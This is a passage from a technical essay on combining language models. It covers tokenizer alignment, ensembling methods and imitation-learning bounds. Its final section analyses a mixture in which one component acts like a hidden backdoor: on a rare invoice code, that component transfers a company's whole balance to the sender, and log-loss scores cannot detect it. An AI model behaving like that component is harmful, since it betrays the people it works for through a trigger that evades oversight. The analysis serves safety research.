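The skip rule improved compression, but the ln N bound doesn't cover it. When the rule applies, the n-gram model gets all the weight, regardless of how well it has predicted so far. Suppose a phrase in *Alice* has been followed by the same word five times, and the sixth time it is followed by a word the book hasn't used before. The n-gram model gives that word a probability of less than one in a million and incurs a loss of about 14 nats. A text with enough such cases could make Nacrith's loss exceed the transformer's by any amount.

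The size of the gain is also hard to explain. On *Alice*, the gain of 0.401 bits per byte is 30% of the transformer's total loss, so the skipped tokens must have accounted for at least 30% of that loss. But these tokens should be easy to predict. By the paper's formulas, if contexts of all four lengths have occurred three times, always with the same continuation, the n-gram model gives that continuation a probability of about 85%, and its entropy is still above 2 bits. After five occurrences, the probability is 94% and the rule applies. (Short contexts that have occurred much more often can also be enough.) A transformer that sees the last 2,048 tokens would normally predict such repetitive text well.

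Even if the rule applied to a third of the tokens in the book, the transformer's loss on those tokens would have to be nearly as high as its average loss. Tacconelli reports skip rates of 30 to 70% on highly compressible text, but doesn't give the rate for *Alice*. Part of the explanation may be that the n-gram model uses the entire document while the transformer uses only the text in its window, but that seems unlikely to be the whole explanation. *Nacrith* is a preprint by a single independent researcher, and nobody appears to have published a replication or a critique, so the figure of 0.39 bits per byte needs checking.

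If the gain is real, a Bayes mixture is a simple way to bring the skip rule within the theory. The rule uses only the past, so "use the n-gram model when its entropy is below 1.5 bits, and the transformer otherwise" is itself a predictor and can serve as a component. A mixture of that component and the transformer alone, with equal prior weights, loses at most ln 2 nats, or one bit, more than the better of the two. It would keep all but at most one bit of the 388,000-bit saving on the first megabyte of enwik8, and would lose at most one bit more than the transformer on a text full of traps.

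The pool could also contain the same rule with 20 different thresholds. The limit would then be ln 21, or 3.0 nats, and neither model would run more than once per token. But the transformer would have to run on every token, so the compressor would lose the time it saves by skipping the transformer.

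## Averaging large language models that use different vocabularies

Nacrith can average its two components because both predict over the same 49,152 tokens. Language models from different developers usually divide text differently. After "Hello", one model may have a single token for " world", while another splits it into " wor" and "ld". The first model's probability for " world" and the second's for " wor" are for different events, so their average isn't a probability for either one.

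Even a token that both models have can mean different things. Suppose an endless string of As and Bs starts with either letter with equal probability, and after an A the next letter is another A with probability 0.7. One model has the tokens A and B. The other also has AA, and its tokenizer, reading from the left, uses AA wherever it can. Both models have learned the string's distribution perfectly. The first model gives A a probability of 0.5 as the first token. The second gives A only 0.15 and AA 0.35, because its tokenizer uses the token A only when the next letter is B.

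*Exact Byte-Level Probabilities from Tokenized Language Models for FIM-Tasks and Model Ensembles* (Phan, Amos and colleagues, 2024) uses a chain of this kind to explain "tokenization bias". Given the token A, the second model assigns zero probability to another A as the next letter, although the correct probability is 0.7. *Sampling from Your Language Model One Byte at a Time* (Hayase, Liu and colleagues, 2026) shows the same effect in a real model, OLMo2-1B. After "Hello" the model gives " world" a probability of 0.03, but after "Hello" and " wor" it gives "ld" only about 0.0005. Its tokenizer never splits "world" that way, so the split never appeared in training.

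### Converting tokens to bytes

The remedy is to work out the probability of the text itself, whatever tokens spell it. The natural unit is the byte, which holds one English letter (a Chinese character typically takes three). The conversion has three steps:

1. List every token sequence that the tokenizer could produce for a text beginning with the string so far. Stop each sequence at the token that reaches or passes the end of the string.
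2. Multiply the model's token probabilities along each sequence, and add up the results. The total is the probability that a text begins with this string.
3. Group the sequences by the byte that follows the string, and divide each group's probability by the total. A sequence that stops exactly at the end of the string needs one more token prediction to supply its next byte.

For the string "A" and the model with three tokens, the list contains AA, with probability 0.35, and A, with probability 0.15, for a total of 0.5. The first sequence continues the string with an A and the second with a B, so the next letter is A with probability 0.35/0.5 = 0.7, the correct value. The two models now agree, and their probabilities can go into the same mixture.

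Phan and colleagues give "yummy" as a longer example. Their tokenizer splits it into "yum" and "my", but a text that begins with "yummy" might also begin with the tokens "yum" and "myu", or "yum", "m" and "yum". An ordinary prompt rules out the last two possibilities.

The list in step 1 would be far too long if it included sequences that the tokenizer never produces. Hayase and colleagues estimate that including them would take about 2 × 10³⁰ tokens of computation on random 100-character passages. Most current models use byte-pair encoding, which builds tokens by repeatedly merging adjacent pieces. Such a tokenizer can produce a sequence exactly when it can produce every pair of neighbouring tokens in it, so a program can discard impossible sequences early. Only the last few tokens then remain uncertain, and the computation falls to 24.2 tokens, compared with 23.5 for an ordinary prompt.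 Generating text byte by byte is still slower than generating it token by token, because an English token covers about 4.5 characters.

Both papers describe the conversion as exact, except that it ignores the small probability real models assign to token sequences their tokenizers never produce. After rescaling, the next-byte probabilities sum to one and depend only on the past, so a converted model can be a component of the mixture. The ln N bound then holds relative to the best converted model.

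The converted models predict about as well as the originals. On English text, OLMo2-1B averaged 0.85 bits per character when predicting tokens and 0.87 after conversion, while reading next-character probabilities straight from the tokenized prompt gave 6.94. A difference of 0.02 bits per character would add up to 20,000 bits over a million characters, far more than ln N for any realistic pool. But this difference is probably weak evidence about the effect of conversion, because Hayase and colleagues measured the two figures at different places in the text, and in a Chinese test with another model the figure fell after conversion, from 3.50 to 3.43.

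The conversion is needed for predicting in the middle of a document, but not for scoring a complete one. Once a text has ended, the tokenizer can only have produced its standard token sequence, so a model's total loss on those tokens is also its loss on the text, subject to the same reservation. One can therefore update the weights after each document using ordinary token losses.

### Alignments that change the probabilities

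Many published ensembles use quicker ways of matching vocabularies. GaC, one of the methods that Chan, Liu and colleagues (2026) review in *Ensembling Language Models with Sequential Monte Carlo*, merges the vocabularies into one list and averages the models' probabilities for each token. In the example with As and Bs, the averages at the start are 0.175 for AA, 0.325 for A and 0.5 for B. After the token A, the model with three tokens gives a second A a probability of 0 and the other model gives it 0.7, so the average is 0.35. The ensemble therefore starts with two As with probability 0.175 + 0.325 × 0.35, or about 0.289. Each model on its own starts with two As with probability 0.35, so averaging has changed the answer even though the models agree perfectly.

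UniTE, another of these methods, merges only each model's most probable tokens, typically the top five or ten. This is reasonable for writing answers, but a predictor that gives every other token zero probability has infinite log loss as soon as a person writes one of them.

In *Probabilistic Token Alignment for Large Language Model Fusion*, Zeng, Liang and colleagues (2025) take each model's top ten tokens and look for the way to move probability from one list to the other with the least overall change in spelling. If "dog" is on only one list, its probability has to move to a different string, which distorts the prediction. Zeng and colleagues use the result to train a single new model, so the distortion affects what that model learns rather than a running mixture. Phan and colleagues criticise an earlier character-level ensemble by Gu and colleagues for ignoring impossible token sequences,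 which can make it divide by zero.

The dominance proof still holds for the distorted models. With Bayes weights, their mixture's total log loss is at most ln N nats higher than that of the best distorted model. The proof does not limit how much higher the mixture's loss is than the original models' losses, and if the alignment removed a token that then occurs, the difference is infinite.

### Choosing one model for each token

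Averaging N language models normally means running all N for every token. Fu, Jiang and colleagues (2026), in *Rethinking LLM Ensembling from the Perspective of Mixture Models*, avoid this when the purpose is to generate text. Before each token they pick one model at random, with probabilities equal to the ensemble's weights λ₁ to λ_N, and sample the token from that model alone. The proof takes two lines:

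P(next token is y) = Σ P(picking model i) · P(model i produces y)

= Σ λᵢ · Pᵢ(y | past)

The second line is the weighted average, so the output has the same distribution as if every model had run.

A model that was idle for several tokens has to process them before it can continue, but it can do this in a single pass, which takes about as long as generating one token. On an H100 graphics processor, two Qwen models produced 58 tokens per second this way, compared with 33 when both ran for every token, a speed-up of 1.78 times. Three 7-billion-parameter models with different vocabularies produced 46 tokens per second instead of 17, a speed-up of 2.68 times. Running the models simultaneously on separate processors helped less, because they had to exchange results after every token.

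Fu and colleagues compared the accuracy of picking one model with that of averaging all of them on GSM8K (school mathematics), MMLU (questions from many academic subjects), BBH (reasoning puzzles) and ARC (general knowledge). Each pool had two or three models with 1.5 to 7 billion parameters. The two methods never differed by more than 1.4 percentage points, a difference one would expect from sampling noise. On GSM8K the two Qwen models scored 79.8% and 79.4% alone, and 83% when combined by either method. The reported scores use the best weights from a grid search, which may exaggerate the gain over single models but doesn't affect the comparison between the two methods.

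The proof requires sampling, because a program that always outputs the most probable token of the average needs every model's probabilities to find it. The proof also requires that each model's alignment can be done separately. UniTE, which Fu and colleagues use, merges the top tokens of all the models into a list that can't be formed from one model's output, so the equivalence may be only approximate for UniTE. Switching between vocabularies can also leave the next model with an impossible token split, such as "Hello" and " wor".

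To update its weights, a Bayes mixture needs the probability each component assigned to the token, including components that weren't used to sample it. If a person has already written the text, each model can compute its probabilities for all the tokens in one pass. A model that has been idle can also catch up in one pass. This saves time but doesn't reduce the arithmetic, because every model still processes every token.

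### Fixed weights, Bayes weights and whole strings

Fu and colleagues keep the weights constant, which gives a different distribution from a Bayes mixture. A third method combines the models' probabilities for complete strings. A simplified version of an example from Chan and colleagues shows the differences. They give one language model two prompts, "My favorite physicist is" and "My favorite author is", and treat each as a separate component.

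Suppose the only possible completions are "Carl Sagan", "a genius" and "a poet", each two tokens long. The physicist prompt gives "Carl" a probability of 0.8 and "a" 0.2, and after "a" it gives "genius" 0.9 and "poet" 0.1. The author prompt gives "Carl" 0.4 and "a" 0.6, and after "a" it gives "genius" 0.1 and "poet" 0.9. The last three columns use equal weights, and the product is the geometric mean of the two string probabilities, rescaled so that the three values sum to one.

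| Completion | Physicist prompt | Author prompt | Fixed weights at each token | Bayes weights | Product over whole strings |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| a genius | 0.18 | 0.06 | 0.20 | 0.12 | 0.13 |
| a poet | 0.02 | 0.54 | 0.20 | 0.28 | 0.13 |
| Carl Sagan | 0.80 | 0.40 | 0.60 | 0.60 | 0.73 |

With fixed weights, "a genius" is more probable under the ensemble than under either prompt alone, because the ensemble can take "a" from the author prompt and "genius" from the physicist prompt. With Bayes weights, the word "a" is evidence for the author prompt, so that prompt's weight rises from 0.5 to 0.75 and "poet" becomes the more likely next word.

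Only the Bayes weights satisfy dominance. The author prompt gives "a poet" a probability of 0.54, so a mixture that satisfies dominance with equal prior weights must give it at least half that, 0.27. The Bayes mixture gives it 0.28, but the fixed weights give 0.20 and the product gives 0.13, so both exceed the ln 2 limit within two tokens.

The Bayes column is also the plain average of the first two columns. A weighted sum of whole-string probabilities is therefore a Bayes mixture, and one can sample from it by picking a single model at the start and using it to generate the entire string.

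Chan and colleagues prove that the expected accuracy of such a sum is the weighted average of its components' accuracies, so it can't exceed the best one's. Averaging with fixed weights at each token can exceed it, but has no guaranteed minimum accuracy. Hayase and colleagues averaged three small models byte by byte with equal weights and scored above the best of them on five of seven tasks. When Phan and colleagues averaged their two best models on GSM8K, accuracy was 55.8%, compared with 61.5% for the better model alone.

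### Sampling a product of whole strings

Products are harder to sample from. The right probability for the first token depends on how well the models agree about everything that could follow it, and the number of possible continuations is infinite. Multiplying the models' probabilities token by token is easier but gives a different answer. In the table's example, it gives "Carl Sagan" a probability of 0.62 instead of 0.73, because the first token's probability doesn't reflect the prompts' disagreement about what follows "a".

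Chan and colleagues use sequential Monte Carlo, which keeps a set of partial strings and corrects their weights as they grow:

1. Extend each partial string by one token or byte, using the step-by-step product.
2. Multiply the string's weight by a correction for the difference between that product and the product over whole strings so far.
3. When a few strings have most of the weight, draw a new set in proportion to the weights, so that promising strings are copied and poor ones disappear.

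In the example, about 38% of the strings start with "a" and 62% with "Carl". After the second token, the correction multiplies the weight of the "a" strings by 0.6 and leaves the "Carl" strings unchanged, so "Carl Sagan" ends up with its 73%. As the number of partial strings grows, the method converges to the intended distribution.

Chan and colleagues tested whether the whole-string product is closer than the token-by-token product to what the two prompts have in common. They took 200 completions from GPT-2 and compared their scores under each product with their scores under the prompt "My favorite physicist and author is". The correlation was 0.958 for the whole-string product and 0.090 for the token-by-token one. Although this is only one pair of prompts, the difference is very large.

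Their main tests combine two prompts or two models, with ten partial strings and 100 questions per task. The models are Llama-3.1-8B, Qwen2.5-7B and the 14-billion-parameter Phi-4. The table shows some of the accuracies, in per cent, for pairs of prompts. The minimum column is for the method that makes each string's probability proportional to the lower of its probabilities under the two prompts.

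| Model and task | Better prompt alone | Minimum | Product | Sum |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama, sorting words | 37.1 | 43.2 | 41.2 | 37.5 |
| Llama, database queries | 36.9 | 42.4 | 41.9 | 39.3 |
| Phi, GSM8K | 15.4 | 28.4 | 33.1 | 3.9 |
| Qwen, GSM8K | 84.8 | 79.1 | 77.2 | 75.0 |
| Llama, MMLU | 58.3 | 57.2 | 54.5 | 49.7 |

The product and the minimum often do better than either prompt alone, and Chan and colleagues conclude that consensus rules beat averaging. But neither rule helped any model on MMLU, and on GSM8K Qwen did better with its stronger prompt alone. The sum column also shows how rough an estimate from ten partial strings can be. In theory, the sum's accuracy is the average of the two prompts' accuracies, which is 10.4% for Phi on GSM8K, but the estimate was 3.9%.

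The sum minimises the average KL divergence from the components to the combination, while the product minimises the average KL divergence from the combination to the components. The product gives zero probability to any string to which at least one component gives zero probability. This would make an imitator more cautious, but it would lose the ln N guarantee, because the loss is infinite if even one component gives zero probability to something the person does.

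Ensembling takes much more computing time than running one model. On one task, Llama alone took 0.33 seconds per question, a token-by-token ensemble took 1.93, and sequential Monte Carlo with ten partial strings took 4.62. Sequential Monte Carlo took between 76 and 155 seconds for models with different vocabularies, which have to work in bytes.

### Which ensembles update their weights

Most of the ensembles described so far have constant weights. Fu and colleagues choose theirs by grid search, and Phan, Hayase and their colleagues use equal weights. With any constant weights, the limit on the regret grows with the length of the text. After T tokens, the limit relative to model i is T · ln(1/λᵢ), where λᵢ is that model's weight. For two equally weighted models and 1,000 tokens, this is 693 nats, compared with 0.69 nats for a Bayes mixture.

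Some ensembles adjust their weights during generation, and Chan and colleagues mention one, PackLLM, which weights models by their perplexity at each step. Perplexity is the exponential of the average loss per token, whereas Bayes weights depend on the total loss. A model whose loss is consistently slightly lower than the others' therefore has only slightly lower perplexity, but it eventually gets nearly all the Bayes weight. Adjusting the weights during generation thus doesn't by itself guarantee the ln N bound.

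An ensemble that already runs every model on a common alphabet could switch to Bayes weights with one extra multiplication per model at each step. If it has a fixed blend that works well, it could keep that blend as another component of the mixture, just as a mixture could include Nacrith's skip rule. The blend would require no extra model runs.

### Models behind commercial interfaces

A Bayes mixture needs each component's probability for whatever the person actually wrote, and byte conversion needs the probabilities of many tokens at once. Anyone who can download a model's parameters can compute these, but a company that offers its model only through an interface decides which probabilities to reveal. In *Bayesian Wind Tunnels for Model Selection*, Dalal, Misra and Parekh (2026) had to use the five most probable tokens or estimates from a few samples to measure how closely frontier models'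 probabilities follow Bayes' rule, and they treat their figures as showing a direction, not an exact size.

Picking one model per token requires only samples, so it works even with an interface that returns only text. Estimating probabilities from samples is much less useful for updating weights. If the token that the person wrote doesn't appear in 20 samples from a model, its estimated probability is zero, which removes that model from the mixture.

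The top five probabilities are at least enough to build a legitimate substitute component, which keeps those five values and spreads the remaining probability evenly over the rest of the vocabulary. If the five add up to 0.9 and there are 100,000 other tokens, each of those gets one millionth. If the next word is one of them and the hidden model gave it a probability of 1/1,000, the substitute's log loss is 13.8 nats instead of 6.9. The mixture's bound holds relative to the substitute, and a single such word can put the substitute 6.9 nats behind the real model, which is as large as the bound's ln N term for a pool of a thousand models.

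## When no component matches the person

Suppose the KL divergence from a person to the best of 1,000 trained models averages 0.01 nats per token she writes. By the chain rule, the divergence over a reply of 1,000 tokens is 10 nats, so a typical reply of hers is about 22,000 times more probable under her own distribution than under the model. Mixing all 1,000 models adds at most 6.9 nats to the total loss of using the best model alone, however much she writes. After a million tokens, the mixture's expected loss could be 10,007 nats higher than the expected loss under her own distribution, and 10,000 of those nats would come from the best model's divergence from her.

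The mixture's total loss is never below that of its best component, so averaging can't close the gap between that component and the person.

### Why a loss score doesn't give the gap

A model's expected log loss on a person's text is her entropy, which is the loss her own probabilities would have, plus the KL divergence from her to the model (*Entropy-Aligned Decoding of LMs for Better Writing and Reasoning*, 2026). A test on her text measures only the sum. A model that loses 2.5 nats per token could be 0.01 nats away from a person whose entropy is 2.49, or 0.5 nats away from one whose entropy is 2.

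One can estimate the entropy of short answers by counting. Each of the travel agent's choices has two possible values, so a few hundred choices give a good estimate of her odds. Counting doesn't work for 1,000-token replies, because there are so many possible replies that a person almost never writes the same one twice, and if someone asks her the same question again, she remembers her first answer. Researchers therefore estimate the entropy of text with a model's log loss. *On the Entropy Calibration of Language Models* (2025) points out that this loss is only an upper bound on the entropy, and that the bound gets tighter as models improve.

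Comparing two models' log losses on the same text gives more information, because the entropy is the same for both and cancels. On the English fiction that Tan, Li and Shen used, Qwen3.5-0.8B-Base's loss was 0.19 nats per byte higher than Gemma-4-31B's, or roughly 0.8 nats per token. Gemma's own gap from the writers can't be negative, so Qwen's gap is at least about 0.8 nats per token. Finding a similar lower bound for Gemma would require a better model.

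Another test can detect a gap even when the entropy is unknown. If a model's probabilities exactly matched the writers', its loss on their text would equal the entropy of the text it generates. *On the Entropy Calibration of Language Models* compares the two at each position in a text, averaging the loss over 5,000 examples. The loss on human text stayed constant or fell slightly as the text went on, while the entropy of the models' own text kept rising. Braverman, Chen and colleagues (2019), in *Calibration, Entropy Rates, and Memory in Language Models*, had found the same drift in GPT-2 and in an older recurrent network. A model generating text continues from its own output, so it can move into text that its training data never contained.

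Passing this test wouldn't prove that the gap is zero. A predictor that gives every token the same probability passes exactly, because it has the same loss on any text. Adjusting a model to pass the test can also make it worse. *On the Entropy Calibration of Language Models* reports that instruction tuning and various temperature settings reduced the entropy of Qwen2.5's output but raised its log loss on human text. These changes therefore moved the model further from human writers in KL divergence. A chat model may be a worse component than the base model it was made from.

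A small gap per token doesn't guarantee that the drift is small either. *Entropy-Aligned Decoding of LMs for Better Writing and Reasoning* gives a worst-case bound on the difference between the two quantities in the test. For a gap of ε nats per token, a text of T tokens and a vocabulary of M, the difference is at most

√(2ε(T + 1)) · (T ln M + ln(1/ε))

With ε = 0.01, 1,000 tokens and a vocabulary of 100,000, the bound is about 51,500 nats. Text of that length can have at most 11,513 nats of entropy, so the bound doesn't limit anything.

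### Comparing whole replies

To judge an imitator by what it writes on its own, Rohatgi and colleagues compare the distributions of whole replies. They use the squared Hellinger distance,

D²(P, Q) = Σ ( √P(x) − √Q(x) )²

where the sum runs over all possible replies x. It is 0 if the distributions are equal and 2 if they never produce the same reply. Unlike KL divergence, it is symmetric and never infinite. If a person never takes some action and an imitator takes it one time in a hundred, D² is about 0.01 in either direction.

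The distance limits how differently the imitator and the person can behave. If every possible reply is given a score between 0 and 1, for example for correctness, the imitator's expected score differs from the person's by at most D, the square root of D². The same bound holds for the probability of any particular kind of reply, because that probability is the expected score when replies of that kind score 1 and all others score 0.

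Under realizability, Foster, Block and Misra (2024), in *Is Behavior Cloning All You Need?*, proved a guarantee that doesn't depend on the length of the replies. Collect n independent replies from the person and pick the component with the lowest total log loss on them. With probability at least 1 − δ, its squared distance from her is at most

2 ln(N/δ) / n

With 1,000 components, 10,000 replies and δ = 1%, this is 0.0023. The imitator's expected score is then within 0.048 of hers, regardless of how long the replies are.

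Let P be the person's distribution and Q a component at squared distance D² from it. For a reply x that the person writes, the expected value of √(Q(x)/P(x)) is 1 − D²/2. Q can have a lower total loss than P only if the product of these square roots over the n replies is at least 1. The expected value of the product is (1 − D²/2)ⁿ, so the probability that Q has a lower total loss is at most e^(−nD²/2). With N components, the probability that any component at distance D or more has a lower total loss than P is at most Ne^(−nD²/2), and setting this equal to δ gives the bound. Each reply counts as one observation, however many tokens it contains.

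### How the lowest log loss can belong to the worse imitator

This proof needs the person's own distribution to be in the pool. For pools that don't contain it, Rohatgi and colleagues define an approximation factor C. It is the smallest number for which the chosen component satisfies

D²(chosen, person) ≤ C · D²(closest, person) + an error that vanishes as n grows

Here "closest" means the component with the smallest squared distance from the person. If C is 1, a learner with enough data does as well as the closest component. Rohatgi and colleagues prove that, for log loss, C can grow in proportion to the length H of the replies, even with unlimited data. The closest component can have a squared distance of ε² while the component with the lowest log loss has a squared distance of order ε²H, which grows with H until it reaches a constant.

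The counterexample needs only two components. In a version with concrete numbers, a person answers questions about trains (77% of them), buses (23%) and ferries (0.1%). She answers train and bus questions with a hundred a's, and ferry questions with a hundred b's. Component A matches her on train and bus questions, but on ferry questions it gives each b a probability of 1/10. Component B matches her on train and ferry questions, but on bus questions it starts its answer with a b one time in five.

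| | A | B |
|---|---|---|
| Replies that differ from the person's | 0.1% | 4.6% |
| Squared Hellinger distance | 0.002 | 0.049 |
| Expected log loss per reply, in nats | 0.23 | 0.05 |

A copies her far more often, but B has the lower log loss. Each ferry question adds 230 nats to A's loss, while each bus question adds just 0.22 nats to B's. More data doesn't help, because after 10,000 questions A is typically about 1,800 nats behind. Longer replies make the problem worse. With 200-letter replies, a ferry question would add 460 nats to A's loss, so B could get about twice as many questions wrong and still have the lower loss.

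C also depends on how small the components' probabilities can be, and it has no limit if they can be arbitrarily small. If the person's probability for a token is never more than W times a component's, C is at most of order H ln W. The floor of 10⁻¹¹ per token that protects a mixture against misprints keeps ln W to at most 25.3, so C could be in the tens of thousands for replies of 1,000 tokens. Since D² can't exceed 2, a guarantee with C that large is useful only if the closest component matches the person almost perfectly.

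A Bayes mixture of A and B also goes wrong, because after 10,000 questions A's weight is about e⁻¹⁸⁰⁰ and the mixture answers as B does. The mixture's loss is within 0.69 nats of B's, as the theorem guarantees, but its replies differ from the person's 46 times as often as A's do.

A constant blend does much better in this example. Suppose the imitator picks A with probability 0.98 and B with probability 0.02 before each reply, whatever happened earlier. Its expected log loss is about 0.005 nats per reply, a tenth of B's, and only 0.2% of its replies differ from the person's. Stacking would find weights close to these, and so would a Bayes mixture whose pool included a few such blends. The blend works because A and B fail on different questions, but the example doesn't prove that blending always prevents C from growing with length.

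### A selection rule that avoids the growth

Rohatgi and colleagues also show that a different way of choosing among components keeps C constant. The ρ-estimator, which Baraud and Birgé developed in statistics, compares every pair of components Q and R by adding up

( √R(x) − √Q(x) ) / ( √R(x) + √Q(x) )

over the person's replies. Each term lies between −1 and 1 and is negative if Q gave the reply more probability. The learner picks the component whose highest total against any rival is lowest. With 10,000 questions about trains, buses and ferries, the ten ferry questions add 10 to A's total against B, and the 2,300 bus questions subtract about 128, so the learner picks A. A ferry question counts for 1, where under log loss it counted for 230.

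Rohatgi and colleagues call this method impractical for large families of models because it requires solving a min-max problem. For a finite pool, a program can try every pair of models. With 1,000 models and 10,000 replies, it would compute about 10 billion terms from the models' probabilities. That computation is negligible compared with running the models.

The weakness for a finite pool is the large constants. In the proof, the factor C is 68, and with 1,000 components, 10,000 replies and δ = 1%, the additional error is 0.35, compared with 0.0023 for log loss under realizability. The estimator may do much better than this worst case in practice. It still selects a single component, so it can't be closer to the person than the closest component is. It also doesn't satisfy the ln N bound, because A's log loss is 1,800 nats higher than B's.

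### Whether the barrier applies to mixtures

Rohatgi and colleagues prove that no training method that adds up a loss for each token can avoid the growth, even with a loss other than log loss, in a setting with a separate prediction rule for each position in the reply. The proof covers any learner that chooses these rules in order. When choosing the rule for position h, the learner may use the person's exact probabilities up to that position and its own earlier choices, but no information about later positions. For every such learner, there is a person for whom C is at least proportional to H.

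The proof uses a guessing game in which the person answers every question with the same string of H bits. At each position, the learner must commit to a guess of the entire string, having seen it only up to that point. Each different guess makes the imitator fail on one of the 2ᴴ possible questions. The ideal choice is to guess the correct string at every position, so that the imitator fails on only one question. A learner that can't look ahead changes its guess often, and either gets the answer wrong altogether or fails on a number of questions proportional to H.

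The errors in this construction are extremely small. For H = 100, the ideal choice fails on about one question in 10³⁰, and a hundred times that rate is still negligible. Rohatgi and colleagues acknowledge this and leave a stronger construction to future work. The bus and ferry example is more worrying in practice because its errors are large enough to notice.

The theorem doesn't cover mixtures, because its definition requires the learner to output a member of the original class, and a mixture of trained models generally isn't one. Without this requirement, according to a footnote, the learner could return the person's own probabilities, which it has access to under the definition. So it remains open whether some way of combining models by per-token losses keeps C constant. Bayes' rule alone doesn't, since the mixture in the bus and ferry example ends up with B's errors.

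Their computational hardness result does apply to predictors outside the class. Under a standard cryptographic assumption, no polynomial-time algorithm can learn certain linear next-token models with a factor C that grows much more slowly than a power of H. But this result concerns an infinite family of models. For N existing models, trying all the pairs is fast enough.

### The same question in KL divergence

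Xu, Yuan and Zhan (2026) argue in *Autoregressive Learning in Joint KL* that C grows because of the choice of Hellinger distance. They instead measure both the learner's error and the best component's error by the KL divergence from the person. The factor can then be made as close to 1 as one likes, whatever the length of the replies, but the error from limited data becomes larger. They prove this both for the component with the lowest log loss and for a mixture with Bayesian weights, assuming a limit on how far a component's probabilities can fall below the person's. The result holds because KL divergences add up exactly over the tokens of a reply, whereas squared Hellinger distances do so only to within a factor of order H.

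By this measure, B is the right choice in the bus and ferry example, because its divergence is 0.05 nats and A's is 0.23. Although the factor no longer depends on the length of the reply, it multiplies the best component's divergence, which Xu and colleagues acknowledge usually grows with length.

KL divergence also gives looser limits on behaviour. Xu and colleagues use Pinsker's inequality, which limits the difference between the imitator's and the person's expected scores to at most √(KL/2). This limit is 0.34 for A and 0.16 for B, while the largest possible differences are 0.001 and 0.046. For a model with a gap of 0.01 nats per token, the limit reaches 1 at 200 tokens, so it gives no information about longer replies.

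Xu and colleagues also prove a lower bound on the error from limited data. For a learner that must select one component, this error can be proportional to H/n, so it too grows with reply length. A mixture can avoid this growth, because Foster and Rakhlin's averaging result still holds if each reply counts as a single example. The mixture's expected excess log loss over the best component is then at most ln N / n nats per reply, however long the replies are, but the inherited gap still grows with their length.

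### What 10 nats can mean

Imitators with the same gap of 10 nats per reply can differ greatly in how closely they match the person. Suppose the gap is 0.01 nats on every token. The squared Hellinger distance is then about 0.005 per token and about 1.84 for 1,000 tokens, close to the maximum of 2. A judge who knew both distributions could tell the person's replies from the model's at least 95% of the time. No approximation factor is useful here, because even C = 1 allows an error of 1.84. Now suppose the model matches the person exactly on 99 replies out of 100 and loses 1,000 nats on the other. The average gap is still 10 nats, but the average squared distance is at most 0.02.

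Rohatgi and colleagues pose as an open problem whether some other notion of misspecification would allow useful guarantees even when the closest component is far from the demonstrator. They also suggest that distances like these may be too pessimistic when the scores people care about have a known structure. For example, a judge might tell the person from the model by her punctuation, even though both give the same advice.

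How much an error matters depends on its consequences, which recorded replies may not show. In *Efficient Imitation under Misspecification*, Espinosa-Dice, Choudhury and colleagues (2025) study learners that can't copy the expert everywhere, such as robots whose bodies or sensors differ from a human's. They argue that such a learner, which can't avoid every mistake, must interact with its environment to find out which mistakes are serious and lead to further errors. In the example with A and B, a wrong first letter about buses could be a harmless typo or send the traveller to the wrong stop, but the log loss would be the same.

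### Adding better or more varied components

One reply is that the pool can be enlarged. Adding models can lower the smallest KL divergence from the person to any component but cannot raise it, and Xu and colleagues make the same point about larger classes. Going from 1,000 to 2,000 models raises the ln N limit by 0.69 nats. If one of the new models is 0.001 nats per token closer to the person than the best of the original models, that improvement offsets the increase within 700 tokens.

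New components help only if they capture something that the old ones miss. When the travel agent began to alternate, adding a million more components that ignored her previous choice would have left the gap unchanged, but adding one that took it into account would have almost closed it. An extra component can even make the imitation worse, measured by whole replies. With only A in the pool, 0.1% of the replies differ from the person's, and adding B raises this to 4.6%.

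One can fairly easily show that a larger pool has lowered the gap by comparing the best component's loss on new text by the person before and after the pool grew. Her entropy is the same in both cases, so it cancels. Showing that the remaining gap is small is much harder. If the loss stops falling as the pool grows, it may be close to her entropy, or all the models may lack the same information, such as what she did yesterday. Asking judges to distinguish her replies from the mixture's doesn't settle this either. If they succeed, there is a gap, but if they fail, they may not know what to look for.

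An experimenter can measure the gap directly if the demonstrator is a language model, because its probabilities are available. Rohatgi and colleagues discuss this situation, in which a smaller model learns from a larger one, and give two more selection methods that use the demonstrator's probabilities to keep C constant. An experimenter could build pools of different sizes and kinds, have each imitate the same large model, and measure how quickly the gap shrinks. The gap could be larger for a person, who may be harder to match than a model of the same general design as the components.

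## A mixture with one component that misbehaves in rare situations

Suppose a company wants a program to act as its bookkeeper would, and mixes ten trained components with equal prior weights. All ten have given the same probabilities to every decision she has made so far, so each still has a posterior weight of 0.1. They differ only in the rare case that an invoice carries a certain reference code, which none of her past invoices carried. She would put such an invoice on hold, and nine components give this probability 1. The tenth gives probability 1 to her transferring the entire account balance to the sender, which she has never done and never would.

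When the code appears, the mixture gives the transfer a probability of 0.1. If the bookkeeper is handling the invoice, she puts it on hold, and the mixture loses −ln 0.9, or 0.105 nats, which is well below the 2.30 nats that the ln 10 bound allows. The tenth component's weight then drops to zero, so it can't cause any further loss. But if the mixture is handling the invoice, it has a one in ten chance of emptying the account.

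Log loss on her past decisions can't reveal the tenth component, because that component has predicted them as well as the others have. If one invoice in a million carries the code, she would have to handle about three million to have a 95% chance of seeing it at least once. A test that included the code would expose the tenth component if each component were scored separately, since the tenth's loss would be infinite. The mixture's score would hardly change. At half a nat per decision, the mixture's total loss over 10,000 decisions is 5,000 nats, and the code adds 0.002% to that.

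### A floor but no ceiling

Dominance sets a floor under the mixture's probabilities. At every step, for every component i and every action B,

M(B) ≥ vᵢ · Pᵢ(B)

where vᵢ is the component's posterior weight. This floor keeps the mixture's log loss low, but it holds for the tenth component too, so it guarantees the transfer a probability of at least 0.1.

There is only an indirect limit on how much probability the mixture gives to an action that the best component would never take, and it comes from probabilities summing to one. If the components that rule an action out have a combined weight of v, the mixture gives that action at most 1 − v. This limit is 0.1 in the bookkeeper's case, but it would be 0.999 in a pool of 1,000 equally weighted components, only one of which rules the action out.

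In a comment on *Formal Solution to the Inner Alignment Problem* (michaelcohen, 2021), the alignment researcher Paul Christiano describes such a case, with N hypotheses about a person, one of them correct, and a series of N decisions that could each be catastrophic. On one decision, which nobody can identify in advance, all the wrong hypotheses predict the same catastrophic action. With 1,000 equally weighted hypotheses that agree on everything else, the mixture gives that action a probability of 0.999. If the person acts correctly, the mixture incurs a log loss of 6.9 nats on that decision, which is all the regret the guarantee allows (ln 1,000), and no regret on any other step.

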